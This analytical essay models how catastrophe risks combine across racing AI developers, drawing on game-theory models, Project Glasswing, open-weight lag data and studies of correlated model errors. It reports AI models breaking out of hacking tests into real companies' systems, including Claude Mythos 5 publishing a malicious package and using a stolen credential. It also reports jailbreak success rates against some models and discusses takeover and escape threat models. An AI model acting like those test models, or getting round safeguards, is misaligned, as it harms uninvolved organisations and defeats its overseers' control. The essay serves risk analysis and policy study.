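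### Does another rival make the race more dangerous?

Polborn found that two rivals are the worst case. But in every row of the risk table from Armstrong and colleagues' model, five teams are more dangerous than two with the same level of enmity.

The reason is easiest to see when nobody knows anyone's capability. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk matters only if the team wins, and with n equal teams it wins only one time in n. So each new team gives the others less reason to be careful. The equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With μ at 2 and e at 1, it falls from 1 for two teams to 0.4 for five.

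In Polborn's model, by contrast, a project that goes further than the others endangers itself whether or not it wins. Polborn mentions the winner-only assumption as a difference from the earlier model, and changing that one assumption is enough to reverse the result. Take Polborn's contest, with the same prize and the same relation between recklessness and risk, but let only the winner's recklessness matter. With N projects, the equilibrium risk R then satisfies

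R / (1 − R) = απ(N − 1) / [N(1 + π)].

With α at 3 and π at 0.1, the risks are:

| Number of projects | The boldest project sets the risk | Only the winner's recklessness matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 19.7% |

The middle column shows Polborn's best equilibrium. The last column is a new calculation, which has a unique symmetric equilibrium. In both versions, a small extra step is less likely to decide the race when there are more rivals. Going from two projects to ten cuts the gain in a project's chance of winning from such a step by 64%. But under the winner-only rule, it cuts the chance that the project's own recklessness will matter by 80%, from one half to one tenth, so the temptation to be reckless grows.

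The winner-only rule doesn't always make extra rivals dangerous. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, so that capability counts for much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of five is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge is the more useful policy, since splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

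In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh describe this model as the game of Armstrong and colleagues with market structure added. Their description suggests that the danger comes from whichever firm arrives first.

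That leaves two differences between it and Polborn's earlier result. They disagree on whose recklessness counts, and safety now uses up resources that could have gone to speed, whereas in Polborn's earlier model a restriction only makes the system weaker. The table suggests that the first difference is enough on its own to change the result, at least in that example. The second gives firms a further reason to neglect safety, but it also makes the effect of a new entrant depend on whether it brings its own resources or draws on the industry's existing ones.

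Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for a firm rather than a positive one. The firms race anyway, much as countries do in Tan's "suicide region". Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because the firms can use the resources to increase safety as well as speed. If there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few firms are racing.

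In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A firm that could credibly commit to a slower and safer pace might also lead its rivals to slow down, which could leave all of them better off. A new entrant can also make the race safer if it has different aims. In the model, a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed can encourage private firms to be more careful, even though it adds a competitor.

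## Can one safe project protect everyone?

A cautious newcomer can make its rivals more careful, but some people expect a safe project to do far more than that. Under the best-shot rule its safety is everyone's safety, however reckless the others are. For AI, this could come about in three ways, which depend on different things:

| What the safe project does | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Discovers a safety method for all projects | Even the least careful project learns the method and uses it |
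| Uses its AI to defend everyone against unsafe AI | Defence can keep up with attack and reaches possible victims in time |
| Stops the other projects before they finish | Its lead lasts long enough, it has some means of stopping them, and its own AI is safe |

### A discovery helps only where somebody uses it

Discovering a safety method, such as a way to tell when an AI system is deceiving its users, is close to a pure best-shot good, as research often is. But a published method protects nobody until developers use it, and the least careful project can matter most at that stage.

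Suppose two projects each have a 20% risk, and one discovers a way of training AI that cuts the risk to 2%. If only the discoverer adopts it, the total risk falls from 36% to 21.6% with independent failures and stays at 20% under a common threshold. If both adopt it, the total risk falls to 4% with independent failures and to 2% under a common threshold.

For projects that start out equally dangerous and face a common threshold, the fall in the shared risk is roughly

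max(d₁, …, dₙ) × min(u₁, …, uₙ).

Here dᵢ is the reduction in risk that project i's best method would bring if fully used, and uᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how fully project i uses the best method available. If the best method would cut the risk by 18 percentage points and the least careful project uses it halfway, the risk to everyone falls by 9 points. A bigger research budget for the leading laboratory can raise only the first factor, and the product is still zero if one project ignores the method.

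Publishing a safety method saves other projects the work of discovering it, but using it may still take extra computing power or months of testing. Each project deciding whether to adopt the method therefore faces the same choice between restraint and racing.

Blomquist and colleagues, in their Oxford-led report, find public goods at three levels of AI safety. The technical level includes safe and reliable AI systems, as well as evaluation tools and safety protocols that many developers can share. The knowledge level consists of scientific understanding, which becomes more valuable as more people contribute to it. The institutional level covers ways of governing AI, such as protocols for responding to incidents. Most of the inputs are not public goods, because computing power, research funding and specialists are scarce and whoever has them can keep them from others. According to the report,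 safety measures protect people beyond their creators "once developed and implemented", but the least careful project can fail to implement them.

The report also warns that safety and capability are hard to separate. Some safety measures make an AI system more capable, and others need a very capable system to work. This overlap might help a safety method spread, since even a reckless developer wants its AI to be reliable. But it also gives whoever discovers the method a reason to keep it secret, and Blomquist and colleagues expect states to do so when they fear losing a technological advantage.

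Adoption seems uneven. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay by the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and a laboratory may run tests without publishing them. Still, ways of training models to refuse such requests were publicly known, so the gap in the CAISI test probably wasn't due to a lack of available methods.

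### Can a safe AI hold off an unsafe one?

A defender doesn't need the reckless project's cooperation. Suppose the careful project has a 2% risk, the reckless one has an independent 20% risk, and the careful project's AI, if it is safe, prevents a fraction k of the catastrophes that the reckless one would cause. The total risk is then

1 − 0.98 × (0.80 + 0.20k).

The total risk is 21.6% with no defence, 11.8% if the defence works half the time, and 4% if it works nine times in ten. A perfect defence would reduce it to 2%, the careful project's own risk.

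How large k could be depends partly on whether a safe AI can match an unsafe one. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out a condition under which it could. The assumption is that for any strategy that an AI with goals its makers didn't intend (an *unaligned* AI) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning useful for many goals, because people don't yet know exactly what they will want. The name comes from a proof that in certain symmetrical games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it.

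If unaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources, the humans with the other 99% could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. Each group would copy the AI's strategy, so together they could expect to end up with 99% of the influence. This is reassuring, but it is weaker protection than the best-shot rule would give, because if the unaligned AI started with half the resources, the safe side could expect to keep only half the influence. The assumption is also about influence, not survival. Somebody with 1% of the world's resources might be able to start a deadly pandemic, and everyone else couldn't undo it by being able to start one too.

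In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that safe AI may have a built-in disadvantage. An AI that stays under human control by respecting what its user wants now will also respect the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An unaligned AI can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the AI would act on what people would want after reflection, including gaining influence and staying in control of it, and not just on narrow instructions. Dai suspected that the argument used a narrow sense of what people want to show that the AI was safe and a broad one to show that it was competitive. Christiano doubted that this hid any important problem.

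They also disagreed about how much patience would help an unaligned AI, which may care more about the distant future than most people do and so invest more in it. Christiano thought this would give it a one-time advantage, but Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. These arguments don't show that safe AI would lose, but they mean researchers would have to work to make it equally strong, so Dai suggested treating equal strength as a goal rather than an assumption.

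Defence can also change what a rival does, and a mediocre defence can be worse than none. In the earlier race between two countries, each racer added 5 units of harm under the summation rule. Suppose a restrained country's AI prevents a fraction k of the harm from a lone racer. With a competitive gain of 7, the prisoner's dilemma turns into chicken once k is above 40%, because a country facing a racer then does better to hold back and keep its defence than to race too. With a gain of 4 and no defence, both countries would hold back. But if k is 30%, a lone racer gains 4 and causes only 3.5 of harm to each side, so one country races and both suffer harm they would otherwise have avoided.

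### Project Glasswing

The best real test of this kind of protection so far comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026), which gave selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The plan was for defenders to fix their most important software before attackers had a comparable model.

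The model was ahead of its rivals, at least in building cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's analysis of the public evidence, puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws.

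The new model's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The new model found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data.

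By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Fixing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

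Six months later the backlog had grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the model had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by early November, and that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

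Critics have made the record look worse than this. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compares all 37,966 candidates with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger listed as fixed, and calls the result a staggering failure. But most of those candidates had never reached a maintainer, and the ledger lagged behind Anthropic's own count. It also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, as the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes. Anthropic's model does seem to exaggerate the danger, though. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

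The head start lasted five months at most. By early September the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had released GLM-5.3 with weights that anyone could download. The model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). In tests at Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

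It is hard to say whether the defence held. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. But that was only about a month after the release, and attackers don't usually disclose which model they used. In late November, Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, described growing concern after outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere. Those attacks can't count for or against Glasswing unless investigators establish what tools the attackers used. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it traced to Anthropic. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones first.

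Glasswing came closest to the best-shot rule where a partner owned the software and could repair it. Elsewhere, one company's discovery had to go through reviewers and maintainers before it reached users, who are protected only once they install the patch. The time available for this is also shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

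### A leader that stops the rest

If safe AI can't compete with unsafe AI, Dai saw two alternatives. One project could gain a big enough advantage to take over the world and prevent unaligned AI from arising, or governments could be persuaded to prevent it together. In the first case, the outcome would depend on whether that one project was safe. The project would also need a legal, technical or military means of stopping its rivals, and would have to use it before they finish. A private company has few lawful ways to do this without government backing.

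Anthropic proposes a milder approach in its policy essay. It wants democracies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by controlling chip exports and cracking down on the copying of American models. Anthropic considers AI under an authoritarian government a grave danger even if the AI works as intended. It also argues that a close race puts pressure on companies to skip safety tests and makes governments hesitate to regulate, and that the United States would have more influence over AI safety in China if it were well ahead.

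The first of these safety reasons fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. But the leader has to use its lead to take them. It also has to gain that lead, and if rivals can copy its models, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do, its progress partly speeds them up too. The essay itself warns against picturing a race with a finish line. Without a finish line, a leader that never stops its rivals has to stay ahead indefinitely.

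*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a forum post about a hypothetical leading developer called Magma, treats alignment as a matter of degree that depends partly on luck and partly on how much a developer puts into testing and training. A developer that rushes to take the lead for the sake of safety therefore makes its own AI less safe.

### When both projects think they are the careful one

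A careful project can still reduce the total risk by hurrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 20% risk. The winner stops the loser, so only the winner's risk counts. If each is equally likely to win, the total risk is 11%. If the careful project speeds up, its own risk rises to 5% but its chance of winning rises to 75%, and the total risk falls to 8.75%. In this example, even a developer that cares only about preventing a catastrophe should race.

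Suppose that each project believes it is the careful one, as both countries might in Tan's race. Each speeds up, adding 3 percentage points to its own risk, and their chances of winning are even again. Each side now puts the total risk at 14%, compared with 11% if both had held back. But neither wants to slow down alone, because it thinks that would raise the total to 17.75%. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though both want only to avoid a catastrophe. If both are in fact careful, they have raised the true risk from 2% to 5%.

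Something like this disagreement already exists. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds and said it had added several layers of protection. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly given such a reason before. Fasano and colleagues, however, concluded that the model had no meaningful safeguards, and reported that the attacks that worked on it failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Their test is better evidence than either company's description of itself, but it is still a test of one company's model by a competitor. Anthropic had also said in May that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for models of this kind.

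ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence in its views on China to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. Whether or not that is fair, each project's best choice in the invented example depends on how much riskier it thinks its rival is. A project does best to race whatever its rival does only if it thinks the rival is more than 9 percentage points riskier. If both think the difference is between 3 and 9 points, the game is a stag hunt. If both think it is less than 3 points, each does best to hold back even if the other races.

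## Which rule fits which AI catastrophe

Whether a rival's carelessness endangers anyone else depends on what goes wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes five catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. An AI with goals its makers didn't intend might take power. Somebody might use an obedient AI to dominate the world. A state might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. AI might disrupt one part of society after another until the whole system collapsed. Or people might hand so many decisions to obedient AI systems that they gradually lost control.

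Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call these risks independent, meaning that each rests on different assumptions, so dismissing one gives little reason to dismiss the rest. If each had a 5% chance and they were also statistically independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

The projects may not fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all projects share a flaw with a 10% chance of leading to an AI takeover, and that each project also has its own 5% chance of losing its model to thieves who misuse it disastrously. One project then creates a 14.5% risk of catastrophe, and two create an 18.8% risk. The second project adds 4.3 percentage points, all from theft. The weakest-link rule can therefore fit AI takeover while the summation rule fits the misuse of stolen models, even for the same two projects.

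Adding up published estimates for different kinds of risk can mislead, though. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds. For each of 18 risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more if organisations and governments carry on as they are. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the categories overlap, since an AI that helped somebody build a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". The survey also counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is far short of ruin for everyone.

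The table gives the rule that seems to fit each kind of catastrophe best.

| Catastrophe | Closest rule | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of one very capable AI | Between weakest-link and summation | Moderate |
| Misuse of a model that anyone can download | Weakest-link | Strong |
| Misuse of a stolen model | Summation, until a similar model is freely available | Moderate |
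| War between rivals | None of them | Weak, because the evidence is mostly argument |
| Gradual harm from many systems | Summation | Strong, but mostly by definition |

### One AI that nobody can control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, whoever built it. Developers train an AI until it behaves well instead of writing its goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this leaves it with goals that nobody chose. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence whose goals had drifted as far from its makers' intentions would, they argue, have uses for the resources that people live on and be able to take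 them.

The argument contains two claims about how risks combine. One is that a single superintelligence could overpower everybody, so one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The other is that every project using today's methods has the same flaw, so the failures have a common cause. If both are true, the weakest-link rule fits, but a careful project is hardly safer than a reckless one, and only refusing to build counts as restraint.

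Independent failures would also come close to the weakest-link result, as in the earlier example with an 80% risk. If two projects each had a 95% risk, the second would add less than 5 percentage points to the total.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to doubt that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe by questioning whether any particular level of AI would bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. If AI improves in many small steps, a system at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They are writing about states, but the point also applies to an AI acting for itself. If it escaped into a world of near-equals, it would have to defeat them or win them over.

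That reply works only if the AIs nearly as capable as the escaped one are on people's side. If they share its flaw, they may join it, so relying on them for protection also means betting that the flaw isn't shared. The reply also assumes that the AIs' capabilities stay close together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that AI systems that speed up AI research could turn a short lead into a large one.

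One can also dispute the flaw itself. Training gives imperfect results, but developers can test each system and correct the next one before it becomes much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a correction that works on a weak AI may fail on one strong enough to win, and nobody would get a second try. No experiment on present systems can settle this. So one failure is probably enough for a catastrophe if the failing AI is far ahead of all others, but may not be if it has many close rivals.

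The winner-only rule seems less suitable if AI development continues after the first AGI than it does in models where the race ends there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might be safe and a more powerful successor might not be. A safe winner would end the danger only if it also stopped later projects, including its own, from building an unsafe system.

### A model in the wrong hands

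If one developer's model refuses to help with an attack and another's complies, attackers will use the second, and the first developer's safeguards will protect nobody. This is close to Hirshleifer's island, except that attackers look for the weakest safeguards.

Some AI projects have very weak safeguards. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyberattack and hazardous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download and modify it, so its developer can't add safeguards to the copies later. Once such a model is available, a second one with the same abilities adds little danger.

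A model with no safeguards can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable enough. The number of projects that could soon reach that level of capability depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability in early 2026.

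Open-weight models seem to lag slightly further behind closed ones on cyberattacks. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

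Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are, because developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

The right rule therefore changes over time. Suppose the first model that could help an amateur start a pandemic is closed. For some months, only the leading companies' safeguards and security matter. Then somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same, and the risk depends on the least careful release. The leaders' precautions give defenders those months to prepare, but they can't keep the risk low afterwards.

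During those months, the risk of theft adds up across companies, because each one that holds such a model is another target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that only the highest would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

For hacking, the time when governments could keep powerful tools out of the wrong hands may already be over. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, believes it is, and thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, implied as much in a June warning.

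### War between rivals

The risk of war arises from how two states see each other, so it can't be assigned to either project alone. A state may attack because it fears that a rival is about to gain permanent dominance, and that fear depends on how far one is ahead of the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of war is 1% if both states hold back, 6% if only one races and 4% if both race. The first state to race raises the risk by 5 percentage points, but the second lowers it by 2, which none of the aggregation rules allows for. A government that expected its rival to race would then have a safety reason to race too, even if it didn't care about the prize.

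The second racer might just as easily add danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two racing states may disagree about which is ahead. Each may then go to war expecting to win. It also warns that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which states rely on to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods. Even if he is right, a state that wrongly fears a first strike could be quicker to fire in a crisis.

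Accidental war is closer to summation, because each state's automated systems could misread a warning and launch missiles on their own. A state falling behind has the most reason to automate, since it may fear losing its weapons before anyone can give an order. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, the "dead hand", for much the same reason.

The number of states matters here, not the number of companies. Five American companies racing each other don't create new pairs of nuclear rivals, though they may speed up the race between the United States and China.

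### Harm that builds up from many systems

AI can do gradual harm even if no single project fails. Every system might do what its user asks, yet together the systems could leave people unable to run their economies or governments without AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore don't expect better alignment alone to prevent this kind of catastrophe.

Suppose five companies each cause 3 units of disruption, and society's breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 units. The total is 15, which gives a 50% chance of collapse. If one company halves its contribution, the total falls to 13.5 and the chance to 45%. Because the total matters, even the most careful company can lower the risk a little further, whereas in Polborn's model, which also had a hidden threshold, only the boldest project's level mattered.

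Real disruptions may not simply add up. Ten thousand businesses that rely on AI in different ways may cope with a fault in one system, but if they all relied on the same model, a fault in it would affect them all on the same day.

### What the 2026 break-ins had in common

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. In one respect, this was a common-cause failure. Anthropic traced its cases to tests run with Irregular, an outside testing company. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a Meta spokesperson also blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Straits Times reports in *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Irregular said the Google incident involved the same issue.

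In OpenAI's best-known case, however, an agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). But Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies whose models got out during Irregular's tests, so the two articles may describe different incidents. In a British government test, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

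The models also behaved differently once they were online. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases when it realised that it had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic found more variety among its own models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.
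- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Systems from the same company can evidently respond quite differently to the same opportunity.

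Several companies having similar incidents is weak evidence that their models would fail together. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If four companies each carried out that many runs, and incidents occurred independently at that rate, all four would have at least one incident about 82% of the time. The timing of the reports isn't strong evidence either, because Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed its own case.

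The break-ins were also far from catastrophic. Anthropic found no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. But the break-ins do show that a supplier can be a common cause of failures at rival companies. If several companies use the same tester and it misses a dangerous ability in one model, it may miss that ability in the others too.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

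A better way to test for common causes is to give many models the same task and record when they go wrong together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and more answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

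Models also make the same mistakes in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a correct model helps only if people know which one to believe. This is a problem for any best-shot hope that the safest AI will protect everyone.

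These figures describe which mistake two models make when both are wrong, but shared risk depends more on whether they go wrong on the same occasions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave 15 open-weight models from five families a set of false claims and counted how often two models accepted the same one. The correlation between the errors in their written answers was about 0.25. If two projects each had a 20% risk of failure and their failures had that correlation, the risk of at least one failure would be 32%, much closer to the 36% for independent failures than to the 20% for a common threshold.

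Pairing models from different families reduced shared errors only slightly, if at all. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to just 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that rate rose slightly. How often each model was wrong mattered at least as much as how similar the two were.

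Errors seem to be much more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Part of the 0.77 may come from the questions, since when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. If the same figure applied to catastrophic failures, two projects with a 20% risk each would have a total risk of about 24%, close to the weakest-link result of 20%.

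Correlation is worse when one system's good judgement would be enough to prevent harm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some were no doubt weak candidates, but shared mistakes could shut out good ones too. Developers who use one AI to check another face a similar problem, because the checker may miss the same errors that the other AI makes.

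These studies suggest that different models are unlikely to fail completely independently. But a model's mistakes on legal questions are a poor guide to whether it would seize power, and nobody can measure how often AI takeovers would coincide. More accurate models tend to share more errors, which is a reason to expect more failures with common causes as AI improves. The evidence doesn't yet justify assuming that a second project adds no risk.

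### How unequal are the projects?

As in the opening example, the weakest-link and summation rules give similar estimates of total risk if one project is far more dangerous than the others. How much the choice of rule matters therefore depends on how unequally dangerous the real projects are.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest public comparison of companies' safety practices. In its July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies. The scores follow the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0. One of the six areas, "existential safety", covers preparation for the most extreme risks.

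| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The overall grades suggest a wide gap between the most and least careful companies. That gap supports the weakest-link rule for misuse, especially because Z.ai and DeepSeek release capable models that anyone can download. The existential-safety grades are much closer together, and all are poor. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

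The scores aren't probabilities of disaster, and a company with half the score isn't twice as dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The institute also wants the grades to put public pressure on companies, a reasonable aim that gives it little reason to be generous. Anthropic ranked highest, yet it built the model that published the malicious package.

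Still, nothing in the Index suggests that one leading company is prepared to prevent loss of control while the others aren't. If the leaders are about equally unprepared, the total risk depends heavily on whether they would fail together. If two projects each carried a 20% risk and their failures had a correlation of 0.25, stopping either one would lower the total risk from 32% to 20%.

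## The argument that one developer's restraint makes no difference

A developer may accept that its own AI could cause a catastrophe and still argue that stopping would protect nobody. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will go on building advanced AI anyway.
2. Their projects are at least as dangerous as this developer's.
3. One more dangerous project adds little to the risk that the rivals already create.
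4. This developer's restraint won't change what the rivals do.

If all four premises are true, a developer that stops gives up its chance of winning and leaves everyone in about as much danger as before. But whether each premise is true depends on how the projects' risks combine, and a rule for combining risks that makes one premise true can make another false.

### Rivals that go ahead anyway

Rivals are sure to go ahead only in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best whatever anyone else does. The earlier race between two countries, with a competitive gain of 7 and a shared loss of 10, was a prisoner's dilemma under the summation rule. But under that rule a second racer adds as much harm as the first, so the premise that one more project adds little is false. Under the weakest-link rule a second racer adds no harm, but the race was a stag hunt, in which rivals would hold back if they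 expected the others to. Both premises are true together only if the gain outweighs the loss even under the weakest-link rule, as it did when the gain was 12, or if the rivals already distrust each other too much to stop.

In *EAs forgot what “marginal” means*, Elmore (2025) objects to treating rivals' future conduct as settled. She thinks many effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, take for granted things that haven't happened and may never happen, perhaps because somebody prevents them.

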